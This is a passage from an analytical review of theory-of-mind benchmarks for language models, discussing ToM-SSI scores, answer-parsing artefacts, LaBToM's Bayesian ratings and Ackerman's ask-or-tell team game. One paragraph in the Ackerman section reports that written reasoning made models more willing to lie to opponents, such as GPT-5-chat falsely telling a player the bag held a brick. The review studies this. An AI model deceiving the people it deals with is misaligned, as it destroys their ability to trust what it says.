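Every model did badly when the target agent had to infer what two others had told each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest at 24.8%, compared with 78.3% for people. It answered 75.8% of the belief questions correctly but only 44.2% of the percept questions. GPT-4o did better on percepts, with 88.0% correct, than on beliefs, with 19.8%.

With text input, Claude and GPT-4o both scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the belief questions, and five smaller or open models got none of the 400 right. A model that gets every four-option question wrong must be favoring a particular wrong answer, unless its answers are unusable.

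Bortoletto and colleagues show one of these errors, made by Llama-3.2-11B in the newsroom scene. A3 has said "Photograph", the one piece A1 lacked, and A1 has said "Press Release", the one piece A3 lacked. Llama concluded that A2 thinks A3 is still missing Press Release, because A3 didn't say it, and that A1 is still missing Photograph, because A1 didn't say it. It treated any piece an agent hadn't said as unknown to that agent.

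ToM-SSI attributes most errors of this kind to models overlooking that agents can see each other's starting knowledge. That doesn't quite fit the printed example, because Llama listed everyone's starting pieces correctly but didn't add the piece each reporter had just heard.

A very literal reading of the prompt may also explain some of the low scores. The rules state that agents can see each other's positions, movements and starting information, but they don't list speech. Someone reading them literally could decide that A2 doesn't know the two reporters exchanged anything, and would then choose the same answer as Llama. People got 88.3% of these questions right, so most of them evidently assumed that A2 could tell.

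Claude's answers about intentions are evidence against this explanation for Claude. If A2 thought that nothing had changed, she would have one piece to offer each of the three reporters and no reason to prefer any of them. But Claude picked the right reporter 75.5% of the time. It seems to have taken the exchange into account when predicting what A2 would do, but not when describing what she believed. Saxena and colleagues found the reverse with short stories, where a model identified mental states well but predicted behaviour badly. Alternatively, Claude may have chosen the silent reporter only because the other two were busy with each other.

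### What the printed errors can show

All the error cases in the paper come from Llama-3.2-11B. Bortoletto and colleagues chose it because it had the best percept scores with pictures on the two tasks they found hardest, simultaneous messages and mixed attitudes. But its PBI scores on those tasks were 0% and 5%, so its mistakes may not resemble those of Claude or GPT-4o.

In one example, set at a charity bake sale, the target agent A2 starts with all four pieces of information, including Price Tag. A1 says "Price Tag" and A3 says "Customer Feedback", which leaves A0 as the only baker who still needs something. Llama recalled A2's starting knowledge incorrectly, writing that she had three pieces and lacked Price Tag, so it sent her to A1 to learn it.

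The researchers report that this was the typical cause when Llama got the percept and belief questions right but the intention question wrong. There can't have been many such cases, because Llama answered only 1.0% of the belief questions correctly in this task (four scenes out of 400).

In the art gallery, where A2 wants to inform A1 but not A0, Llama chose Material Source instead of Art Piece Title. The ToM-SSI paper attributes this to Llama missing that A1 could pass the secret on to A0, and Llama's answer never considers that possibility. But Llama also said that A1 already knew Art Piece Title, which was false. If that were true, Material Source would be the only thing left to tell A1. The example therefore shows a memory error at least as clearly as a failure to think one step ahead.

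Even the example of a correct answer includes a false justification. At the tech conference, Llama rightly had A2 say "Q&A Session", but claimed this was the only piece A1 lacked. A1 also lacked Future Trends, which A2 needed to keep from A0. Llama got 20.2% of the intention questions in this task right, slightly below chance, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky.

### The same scenes as text and as pictures

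For the leading models, switching from text to pictures had a drastic effect on the percept question. These are the results for the single-message task:

| Model | Percept accuracy, text | Percept accuracy, picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 14.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 82.5% | 87.8% |
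| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.8% | 84.5% |

GPT-4o's text score shows that it could apply the rule about hearing and handle the question's wording. It did worse when it had to get the positions from a picture.

The two small open models at the bottom did better with pictures, but they may have assumed that the two agents were in range of each other, as they always are, rather than seen the grid more clearly. This is quite plausible, since Qwen2-VL-7B got only 16.0% of the belief questions and 0.8% of the intention questions right with pictures in the same task.

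The larger models' belief scores are odd in a different way. With pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 16.5% of the percept questions right but 91.0% of the belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 30.2% and 99.2%. If Claude had answered the belief questions as though A2 had missed the message, it would have had to choose between two pieces she lacked, and would have been right about half the time. Instead, it nearly always answered as though she had heard the message.

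On the belief questions, these models behaved much like a solver that ignores distance. They may have assumed that a message reaches its audience, or noticed that the question allows only one missing piece and ruled out the one somebody had just mentioned. Either way, the high belief scores are poor evidence that the models tracked who could hear.

The uncertain-message task separates grid reading from the other skills even more sharply. With pictures, o4-mini got 100% of the belief questions and 95.5% of the intention questions right, but 33.5% of the percept questions. Its PBI score was 32.8%, close to its percept accuracy. A low PBI score here means that the model failed the question about positions, so we learn almost nothing from it about whether the model can reason from what agents know to what they will say.

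### Why 14% on a yes-or-no question isn't guessing

A model that guessed on 400 yes-or-no questions would almost always score between 45% and 55%. GPT-4o scored 14.2%, so either something pushed it towards the wrong answer or many of its answers didn't count.

GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.2%, 14.8% and 16.5%, and misreading the picture could produce scores this low. On the design studio's 6×6 grid, only 110 of the 630 possible pairs of cells are neighbours. A model that placed the speaker and listener at random would make them neighbours, and therefore in range, about 17% of the time. They are always in range, so the model would be right about 17% of the time, however the question was worded.

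GPT-4o's written reasoning supports this explanation. Bortoletto and colleagues found that it often set up a coordinate system for the grid, but that the system changed from one scene to the next and GPT-4o often misplaced agents even by its own coordinates. It was more accurate when it described relative positions, such as one agent being to the right of another.

A newer small model has a similar weakness. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on pictures of coloured squares in a nine-cell grid. The model located a square correctly 70.8% of the time when answering with a cell name, but only 42.5% of the time when answering with pixel coordinates. Some apparent vision errors may therefore come from difficulty turning a position into numbers.

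Misreading can't explain every error, though. In the mixed-attitude task with pictures, GPT-4o got all 400 belief questions right, but all 400 percept questions and all 400 intention questions wrong. The answer to the intention question doesn't depend on where anyone is standing, and GPT-4o got 55.5% of these questions right when the task was given as text. Missing or unusable answers seem a more likely cause than GPT-4o choosing the same wrong piece every time.

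Gemini 2.5 Flash's score also looks suspicious. With text, it got 7.2% of the single-message belief questions right, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash got 100%. The newer model probably wasn't that much worse at finding the missing item in a list. It may have reached its output limit before answering, or answered in the wrong format.

Models must put the letter of their answer between special tags. Llama broke this rule in the bake-sale example by writing its answer in bold instead. Such lapses can hide most of a model's answers from a strict parser. On one task in MedVision, a benchmark of medical-image measurements, the share of Llama-3.2-11B's responses with a readable answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9% when a second model looked for answers outside the required tags (*LLM-judge output parsing*). These figures don't measure accuracy, but the strict rule had counted nearly all of the unreadable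 responses as failures.

Bortoletto and colleagues don't report how many answers were unusable, so we can't tell how much of a very low score comes from misreading the grid. The lowest scores, such as those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, shouldn't count as measurements of theory of mind.

### Do the three right answers go together?

If a model reasons from percepts to beliefs to intentions, its errors should cluster. When it misjudges who heard the message in a scene, it should also be more likely to get the beliefs and intentions in that scene wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the PBI score should be close to the product of the percept, belief and intention accuracies.

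Bortoletto and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their published accuracies are enough to do it. For GPT-4o on the single-message task with text, the product is 0.980 × 0.988 × 0.412, or 39.9%, and the reported PBI score is 39.8%. The match is less impressive than it looks. With two accuracies so close to 100%, the PBI score had to fall between 38.0% and 41.2% whatever the pattern of errors. Other cases leave more room for the two figures to differ:

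| Who answered | Task and grid | Product | Reported PBI | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single message, text | 41.7% | 42.5% | 34.2–49.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Single message, text | 34.8% | 34.5% | 20.3–48.5% |
| GPT-4o | Obstructive, text | 44.4% | 45.8% | 34.0–60.0% |
| GPT-4o | Single message, picture | 1.3% | 9.5% | 0–14.2% |
| o4-mini | Single message, picture | 2.6% | 8.8% | 0–14.8% |
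| People | Single message, picture | 82.1% | 85.0% | 81.6–85.0% |

With text, percept and intention errors look nearly independent. Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro got every belief question right in the single-message task, so the published totals show how their percept and intention answers relate. Claude chose the right designer in 170 of the 341 scenes where its percept answer was right (50%), and in 26 of the 59 where that answer was wrong (44%). For Gemini, the shares were 48% and 50%.

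Getting the percept question wrong made almost no difference to the intention answer. This is surprising, because a model that thinks A2 missed the message ought to send her to A3 and so get the intention question wrong too.

One explanation is that the models tracked that A2 had heard but misread questions such as whether it is false that she did not learn something. In that case, the PBI score understates how well they track knowledge. The generator picks the wording at random, so errors caused by it would be unrelated to the models' other answers. Another explanation is that the models never used the hearing range to predict A2's next move, in which case some of their correct answers have little to do with tracking knowledge.

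When GPT-4o was given pictures, its errors tended to fall in the same scenes. In the single-message task, it got the percept question right in 57 scenes, and in 38 of those it got all three questions right. In the other 343 scenes, its intention answer was right at most 20% of the time. It may have read some pictures correctly and reasoned well from them, but the same pattern would appear if certain pictures led to unusable answers on all three questions.

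People's errors also cluster. In three of the five tasks, everyone who got a scene's intention question right also got its percept and belief questions right. This fits the chain of reasoning the benchmark assumes, although a few careless participants could produce a similar pattern.

To settle these points, a researcher would need the models' answers for each scene and the wording of each question. They could then check whether Claude's percept errors came mainly from the negated questions, and whether it picked A3 in the scenes where it said A2 had heard nothing. The code Bortoletto and colleagues released can save each model's output, but their public files don't include those outputs.

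### What newer models might do

No one appears to have published *ToM-SSI* results for models released in 2026, so the scores describe systems from 2024 and early 2025, not current ones. Models have improved a lot on another benchmark, *FANToM*. The 2026 post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that, on a sample of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the strictest all-correct measure, up from 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023.

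*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the narrower skill of following changes on a grid. Six models were each given a starting grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and a list of events. In one kind of problem, pieces slide along a row until they hit an obstacle. The model had to return the value of every cell after the last event, without tools, and a single wrong cell made the whole answer wrong.

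GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the six models, returned a perfect grid 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64 events. Those figures include grids with three and four dimensions. On flat grids, it got 62 of 64 problems right after one event, 60 after eight and 49 after sixteen. When it made mistakes after one event, it got at most five cells wrong.

A *ToM-SSI* scene has at most four agents and one or two events, so tracking positions in the text version should be easy for a model of this kind. Smaller models may still struggle, since GPT-5.4 Mini got only 29 of the 64 flat grids right after one event. The steep drop over longer sequences matters more for games, where agents move and speak for dozens of turns. But Xu and colleagues didn't ask what any agent knows, and a model could follow every move and still lose track of who had heard what.

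They also supplied every grid as a list of coordinates, so their results don't carry over to pictures. The evidence for pictures is less encouraging. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking could copy out pictures of 15×15 grids. When text symbols marked the cells, Claude and ChatGPT got about 91% of the cells right and Gemini got 84%. When the filled cells were plain squares, all three fell to between 60% and 73%, even though many cells were empty and so easy to get right by default.

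Putting text labels inside the squares restored most of the accuracy for Claude and Gemini, but much less for ChatGPT. The way a picture marks its agents may therefore affect a model's score as much as the agents' positions do. *ToM-SSI* pictures contain only three or four agents, compared with at least 24 filled cells in Levental's grids, so they may well be easier for newer models. But until someone checks, a low score on the picture version could still come from misreading the grid.

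## Doors, Keys and Gems: judging statements about what a player knows

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an observer must judge what a gridworld player knows from its movements alone, as in the path-based knowledge task of the 2023 pilot. The player never speaks or hears anything, and the judgments are ratings, whereas in *ToM-SSI* an agent's knowledge depends on the messages it hears and every answer is either right or wrong. After the player has moved, people rate how likely sentences such as "The player initially knew that the red key was in box 3" are to be true, and the researchers check whether a program or a language model gives similar ratings.

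### The puzzle and the raters

Doors, Keys & Gems is a maze puzzle with four gems, one of which the player wants. Some gems are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. Some keys are inside closed boxes. The player sees the whole map but not the contents of the boxes, though it may already have an idea of what they contain.

Ying and colleagues built 20 scenarios and showed animations of them to 42 people. Each animation stopped before the player reached its gem. The participants then wrote sentences about what the player believed at that point and what it had believed at the start. The researchers dropped eight participants who hadn't followed the instructions and about a third of the remaining sentences, which left 241 statements about current beliefs and 228 about initial ones. Only 37 of these 469 statements were about knowledge or ignorance.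 Most of the others were about what the player believed, often with words such as "might" or "likely".

Another 94 people rated statements about current beliefs, and 104 rated statements about initial beliefs. Each scenario had five statements of each kind, three written for it and two implausible ones borrowed from other scenarios. Each rater saw two of the five and scored them from 1 to 7 at several points in the animation. After excluding 12 raters who did badly at guessing which gem the player wanted, the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

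### How LaBToM rates a statement

LaBToM, the program in the paper's title, rates the same statements by Bayesian reasoning. It assumes that the player acts sensibly given its goal and beliefs, and works backwards from the player's moves to the goals and beliefs that would explain them:

1. It lists every combination of a goal, an arrangement of keys in the boxes and an initial belief. To keep the list finite, a belief divides three equal shares of confidence among the possible arrangements. Three arrangements allow ten such beliefs, which makes 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations. The largest scenarios have 5,940.
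2. For each combination, it estimates how far the player would expect to walk after each possible move, averaging over the arrangements the player considers possible. Moves with a lower expected cost are more probable, in proportion to exp(−β × cost), where β sets how reliably the player picks the best move. When the player opens a box, the program removes any arrangement that conflicts with what the player sees.
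3. It gives more weight to the combinations that made the player's actual moves likely.
4. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, translates the statement into a formal language in which each word sets a minimum probability. "Believes" requires the player to be at least 75% confident, "might" 20% and "must" 95%. "Knows" means that the player believes something and it is true.
5. The program compares how well the moves fit with the statement being true and with it being false:

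score = P(moves | true) / (P(moves | true) + P(moves | false))

A score of 50% means that the moves favour neither side.

The formal language has its own terms for "believes", "might" and so on because they make translation easier. Llama's translations had the right meaning 91% of the time, compared with 42% when it had to write out the probability comparisons.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A player needs a red key, which is in either box 1 or box 2. It walks past box 1 and heads for box 2. With three shares of confidence and two boxes, it could have started with any of four beliefs:

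| Player's confidence in box 2 | Chance of these moves | "Believes it is in box 2" | "Thinks it might be in box 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | False | False |
| 33% | 10% | False | True |
| 67% | 40% | False | True |
| 100% | 90% | True | True |

If the four beliefs are equally likely beforehand, the chance of these moves is 90% when "believes" is true and (2 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 17.3% when it is false. The score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.173), or 84%. The weaker "might" statement scores 96%.

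"The player knows the key is in box 2" also requires the key to be there. If the key is equally likely to be there or not, whatever the player believes, the statement is true in one of eight combinations of belief and location. Under the other seven, these moves have an average probability of 27.7%, so the score is 76%, which is fairly high for a player that has never looked inside the box.

In one of the real scenarios, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and turns back towards box 3. At first, both the raters and LaBToM rated "The player believes that box 3 is empty" as more likely true than false. Both lowered their ratings when the player turned back, but by less for the claim that the player had *initially* believed this, since the player might have changed its mind after finding box 2 empty.

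### How closely the ratings agreed

Ying and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall perfectly together and 0 when they have no such relationship. They compared LaBToM with two weakened versions of itself and with two multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The language models' figures are from their best set-ups, which included a written account of the player's moves and people's ratings of the scenario's other four statements.

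| Source of the ratings | All statements | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM without planning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM without false beliefs | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The version without false beliefs assumes that the player already knows where every key is, so it can't explain a trip to an empty box. The version without planning assumes that the player only tries to get closer to its gem and never makes a detour for a key. It still tracks what the player sees, which helps with current beliefs. But it is almost useless for initial beliefs, because an observer has to infer those from where the player chose to look.

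The researchers tuned LaBToM's probability thresholds to fit the human ratings, which could have inflated its correlation with them. But when they used the worst thresholds within a plausible range, the correlation fell only to 0.71.

The comparison with language models is less even, because LaBToM receives the map and rules as exact code, whereas GPT-4o had to read a picture. GPT-4o's results also depended heavily on how the researchers described the moves. Without any sample ratings, its correlation was 0.28 with a bare list of moves and 0.48 when the text also mentioned which boxes the player passed and which gems were behind doors. Replacing the picture with a symbolic description of the map made GPT-4o's ratings worse, so misreading the picture probably doesn't fully explain its weaker results. GPT-4o also gave ratings of 0.8 or more to many statements that people thought unlikely.

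Both language models date from 2024. A newer one, OpenAI's o3, did much better on a related task in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025). Its ratings of which gem the player wanted correlated with people's at 0.52 to 0.81 across five variants of the puzzle. Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.80, so on most variants o3 agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. It was weaker on beliefs in a task about a student looking for a food truck, where its ratings of the student's beliefs correlated with people's at 0.52, compared with 0.80 for a Bayesian program similar to LaBToM.

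### Knowing and guessing right

LaBToM did worst on statements about what the player knew at the start. Even with hand-made translations, its correlation on these was only 0.31, compared with 0.89 on statements about current knowledge. GPT-4o reached 0.51 on the statements about initial knowledge without seeing any sample ratings. There were few of these statements, so the figures for them are rough, but Ying and colleagues have a convincing explanation.

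In one scenario, the player walks confidently past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3. LaBToM gave less than 50% to "The player does not know which box contains a red key", because the player seems sure and may well be right. People gave it more than 50%, apparently because they expect knowledge to be based on something like having looked, and the player hadn't opened box 3 yet. By that standard, my invented player above doesn't know where its key is either, despite the score of 76%.

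This problem arises when an agent's knowledge is inferred from its behaviour, as it also was in the 2023 pilot. The tests with messages avoid it because agents in those tests know only what they started with or have heard.

### Human ratings or a single right answer

A fixed answer is the better standard when the rules determine it, as they do for whether Carla was close enough to hear Ann. But the player's path isn't enough to determine how confident the player was at the start, so an answer key that accepted "believed" and rejected "thought it likely" would often be arbitrary. Graded ratings can record that a statement is plausible but not certain.

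Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that tests of human-like judgment should use such ratings. They gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, two of them on theory of mind, and found that people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. They exempt tasks with an objective standard of correctness, such as proving theorems, where copying human errors may do harm.

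Some of those errors also occur in the maze. In one scenario, the player needs a red key and looks in box 1 first, which implies that it didn't think box 2 was the most likely place to find one. LaBToM therefore gave a score of zero to the statement that the player thought box 2 was the most likely place. People rated the same statement higher as the scene continued. A language model that reasoned correctly here would agree less with the human ratings than one that made the same mistake as people.

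How well a model appears to match people also depends on the measure. Correlation ignores a constant bias, so a model whose ratings were always 0.2 too high could still have a correlation of 1. With hand-made translations, LaBToM's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with people's, compared with 0.47 for the version without planning, but the average differences from people's ratings were almost the same, at 0.195 and 0.200. Averaging the human ratings also loses information, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the raters were certain of one answer and half of the other.

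Ying and colleagues also ran a check that needs no ratings. They scored each of the 469 statements against the path its writer had watched and against one or two other paths through the same maze. LaBToM gave the original path the higher score about 70% of the time. GPT-4o did so for 59% of statements about current beliefs and 38% of those about initial beliefs. Ties counted as failures, and some statements fit more than one path, so a perfect score wasn't realistic. Like GridToM's open and closed doors, this check tests whether a model's answer changes with the evidence.

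### Matching people's answers and matching their reasoning

Even if a language model matched the human ratings closely, it might not have reached them as people do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement about whether models have theory of mind comes from confusing giving the same answers as people with reaching them the same way. They compare this to a lookup table for multiplication, which can return the right product for every pair of numbers it contains without multiplying anything. Adding missing pairs when it fails raises its score but doesn't change its method.

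Hu and colleagues would rather test the solver's method, and they suggest inverse planning, the kind of reasoning LaBToM uses, as one standard to test against. Inverse planning specifies what a solver should represent (goals, beliefs and how they lead to actions) and predicts how its answers should change in new situations. They leave open whether people reason this way. People might instead imagine what they would do in the player's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states.

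A Bayesian program is useful here because its assumptions are explicit. Given those assumptions, it can compute which beliefs best explain a player's path. Removing an assumption also shows whether the program's fit with people's ratings depends on it. The version without planning fits badly, which suggests that people's ratings are sensitive to the player's plans, however people infer those plans.

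A good fit between LaBToM's ratings and people's can't show that people run the same calculation. LaBToM checks thousands of combinations one by one, which no rater could do, and Ying and colleagues leave open how people reach their judgments. LaBToM's answers also aren't a definitive standard for what the player knows, because people seem to reject its definition of "knows". If a language model's answers differ from LaBToM's, the cause could be a misread map, a different interpretation of "might" or a failure to reason about beliefs.

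Researchers can narrow the possibilities by fitting several rival programs to the same behaviour. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with choices in economic games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Of the programs they tried, the one that best fit people's choices accounts for how its own choices will influence its opponent, though a program they didn't try might fit better.

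More direct evidence has to come from inside a model. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how the open model Qwen2.5-14B solves false-belief stories. One group of attention heads signalled that a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads were involved in problems about an outdated photograph and about Python code that kept an old copy of a list. Adding the signal from the photograph problems to the belief problems shifted the model's answers at least as strongly as adding the signal from the belief problems themselves.

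In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Qwen therefore seems to solve these stories partly with a mechanism that isn't specific to minds, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has a mind-specific one. The stories describe what each character saw, so the finding doesn't show how a model would work out a player's beliefs from its path through a maze.

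## Choosing when to ask and when to tell

In most of the tests so far, a language model answers questions about agents it is observing. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the model a player that must decide whether to share information, request it or do neither. The setting is a described room with containers and has no grid or hearing range. What players know depends on whether they were in the room. The study is relevant because it includes models released in early 2026, a year after the newest ones with *ToM-SSI* scores.

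### The rules and payoffs

The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The room contains a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. Players in the room notice everything that happens there, but players outside learn only who enters or leaves. At the end of the scene, the prompt names a player who will have to say what is in a particular container. A right answer earns that player's team one point.

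Before that happens, A can ask any player what a container holds, tell any player what it holds, or pass. A loses half a point for asking or telling and nothing for passing. Questions and statements are private, and players may lie.

In one scene, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a stapler in the bag. B will have to name what is in the bag and would say "apple", so A should tell B about the stapler. In another scene, C puts an orange in the bag, B leaves, and then C leaves. Nobody moves the orange afterward, so B will give the right answer without help.

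| Scene | What B would say | A's team earns if A passes | A's team earns if A tells B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapler has replaced the apple | "Apple" (wrong) | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Orange is still there | "Orange" (right) | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Ackerman built four tasks from scenes like these:

- **Teammate's knowledge:** B is either still in the room and knows the answer, or outside with a false belief. A should pass in the first case and tell in the second.
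- **True or false belief:** B is outside in every scene, and what B last saw may or may not still be true. Again, A should tell B only if B is wrong.
- **Own knowledge:** A must give the answer. A should pass after staying in the room, but ask B after leaving while B and others stayed behind.
- **Teammate or opponent:** A should exchange useful information with B but not help C or D. Lying to an opponent also counts as a success.

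There are 26 kinds of scene. Ackerman gave each model ten versions of each kind, with every version in a separate prompt, and gave ten people one version of each kind. A player that makes the same choice every time scores 50% on any task.

### Keeping track of what a teammate knows

In the main experiment, models had to answer with an action and nothing else. The first word settles whether the model asks, tells or passes, so it has to work everything out internally before writing. These are some of the scores:

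| Model | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Own knowledge | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98.3% | 98.3% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 63.3% | 62.5% | 77.0% |

Ackerman concludes that models from before mid-2025 failed every task when they couldn't reason in writing, and that the best later ones matched people at tracking what others know. The scores support this only in part. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90%, which is far above chance. Among the newer models in the table, only GPT-5.2-chat did well on both tasks about B's knowledge and beliefs.

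A simple shortcut could explain the other models' scores. In the teammate's-knowledge task, B is in the room whenever B knows the answer and outside whenever B is wrong. A model that told B the answer whenever B was outside would score 100% on that task without considering what B believed, but it would score 50% on the true-or-false-belief task, where B is always outside. Opus 4.6 comes close to this pattern, with one mistake in 60 trials on the first task and 24 on the second. Both tasks use the same kinds of false-belief scenes, so nearly all the extra mistakes must have come from telling B the answer when B already had it right.

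GPT-5.2-chat's 98.3% on true or false beliefs is much better evidence of belief tracking, because the model had to compare what B last saw with what was there now. It also had to act on that comparison without anyone asking what B believed.

### Why the models rarely asked

All four newer models in the table scored exactly 50% on their own knowledge. In one scene, C puts an apple in the box and the player leaves while the others stay. The expected action is to ask B, because someone may have moved the apple and, under the rules, the player wouldn't hear about it. GPT-5, answering immediately, passed instead.

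People did about as well on this task as on the others. Ackerman takes the result as a sign that models have specific difficulty representing their own ignorance. He notes that children develop a comparable ability only after age six, later than they pass false-belief tests.

The payoffs make the answer key less certain than it looks. Asking B nets half a point, assuming B is honest. Passing earns a full point if the apple is still there and nothing if it isn't. Asking is therefore better only if the apple is less than 50% likely to still be there, and the prompt gives no way to estimate that likelihood. In one written trace, DeepSeek-R1 worked through these payoffs, decided that the object was probably still in place and passed, which counts as an error. But it also assumed that nothing had changed partly because no change was reported, although under the stated rules such changes go unreported.

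The comparison with the tasks about B is also uneven. In those scenes, the player has stayed in the room and knows what the container holds, so it doesn't have to allow for events the prompt leaves out. The models may be bad at considering unreported events in general, not just at recognising their own ignorance.

A control experiment helps separate these explanations. Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, keeping the payoffs the same. The newer models in the table went from 50% to 100% on their own knowledge, so the odds were probably not why they had been passing. But the list also reminded the player that things can happen while it is out of the room. Most likely, the models could act on this possibility but didn't consider it unprompted.

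With the list, Opus 4.6's score also rose from 60% to 100% on true or false beliefs, which suggests that its difficulty was working out what B believed. The list helped less when an opponent might have to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 68% to 71% on that task, so it still often chose the wrong action even with a list of what everyone knew.

The seven weakest models that Ackerman could still test had more trouble using knowledge to choose an action. When asked directly whether B knew the contents for certain, they were right 86.4% of the time on average, but they chose the right action in only 44.0% of the corresponding trials. For questions about their own knowledge, the figures were 73.8% and 39.3%.

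### What written reasoning changed

When models could reason in writing before answering, the best ones came close to a perfect score on all four tasks, including the one about their own knowledge. When GPT-5 was given the apple scene again, it noted that the others had stayed behind and could have moved things, and it asked B.

The largest improvement was in holding back unnecessary messages. When Opus 4.6 had to answer at once in the orange scene, it told B about the orange. With written reasoning, it first described A's role as helping B answer correctly, then reviewed the events, noticed that B had seen the orange go in, and passed. Writing out who saw what produces something like the list from the control experiment, so it makes sense that both helped.

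De Haan and colleagues reached a similar view from their altered false-belief stories. They attribute reasoning models' advantage to finding the right answer more reliably when the wording changes, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

Ackerman also found that models did better on the own-knowledge task when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" rather than "you". Taking the player's point of view might help, but the evidence is only a correlation, and one of the failures printed in the paper also uses "I".

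Reasoning in writing made models more willing to lie and better at it. In one scene, C has seen an apple go into the bag and will have to name it. GPT-5-chat chose to pass when answering immediately, but after reasoning in writing it told C that the bag held a brick. The lie uses up half a point, but if C believes it, the other team doesn't earn a full one. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman suggests that training aimed at the models' character may be the reason.

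### Adding events and adding changes of belief

To test whether the models were tracking what players knew, Ackerman made the scenes harder in two ways. One set added irrelevant events, such as objects moving between containers that nobody would have to name, without adding changes in what players knew or believed. Another set added more of those changes but kept the same number of events as a comparison set. For example, while B is outside, someone might move an object and then put it back, so B's belief becomes false and then true again.

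Extra events had little consistent effect on models that answered immediately. Across 22 such models, average accuracy on the teammate's knowledge was 68.1% in ordinary scenes and 70.2% in scenes with more events. But extra changes of belief lowered the scores of models that had succeeded at these tasks. Ackerman compares this drop to the limits of human working memory, where holding more things in mind leads to more mistakes.

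This is good evidence that the length of the description wasn't the problem, but weaker evidence that the models represent beliefs. A model might use a shortcut such as "tell B if anyone touched the container while B was away". That works when someone swaps an object once, but fails when they put the original back. Adding changes of belief can therefore make such a shortcut fail more often, even if the model isn't tracking mental states.

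Models that reasoned in writing also did worse with extra changes of belief, and sometimes with extra events. On the own-knowledge task, neither kind of model showed a clear effect, but the models that answered immediately were already near chance and had little room to get worse.

### A story test that most models nearly failed

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They wrote 500 questions about what a story character will do next. The stories average 93 words, and each contains a fact that the character can't know but that would change the character's behaviour.

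In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Deep in the brush, Rufus stops beside an injured person. Mark calls the dog, but Rufus doesn't bring the stick back. The possible answers are that Mark looks for Rufus or calls emergency services. Mark doesn't know about the injured person, so the correct answer is that he looks for Rufus.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 92% |
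| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | 61% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |

Guessing would score 50%, but GPT-4o probably wasn't just guessing. In the printed answers it gives reasons, and sometimes it treats the hidden fact as something the character knew. If it had made this mistake every time, it would have scored near zero, so it must have made it on only some stories.

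Some questions are also debatable. In one, a man attends the wedding of a woman he seems to have loved, and she has secretly planned a thank-you dance with him. According to the answer key, he will leave after giving her a present because he doesn't know about the dance. But a guest could easily stay for the toasts without expecting a dance. Questions like this may lower the scores, but they can't explain the whole gap, because people got 92% right with the same instructions.

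Yang and colleagues also asked models to find plot holes in which a character uses knowledge they shouldn't have. In one story, a duke repeats a phrase that his young charge has only thought to herself. The stories average 601 words. The gap was smaller here, with people judging 76% of the stories correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 judging 68% correctly.

### Running FANToM again

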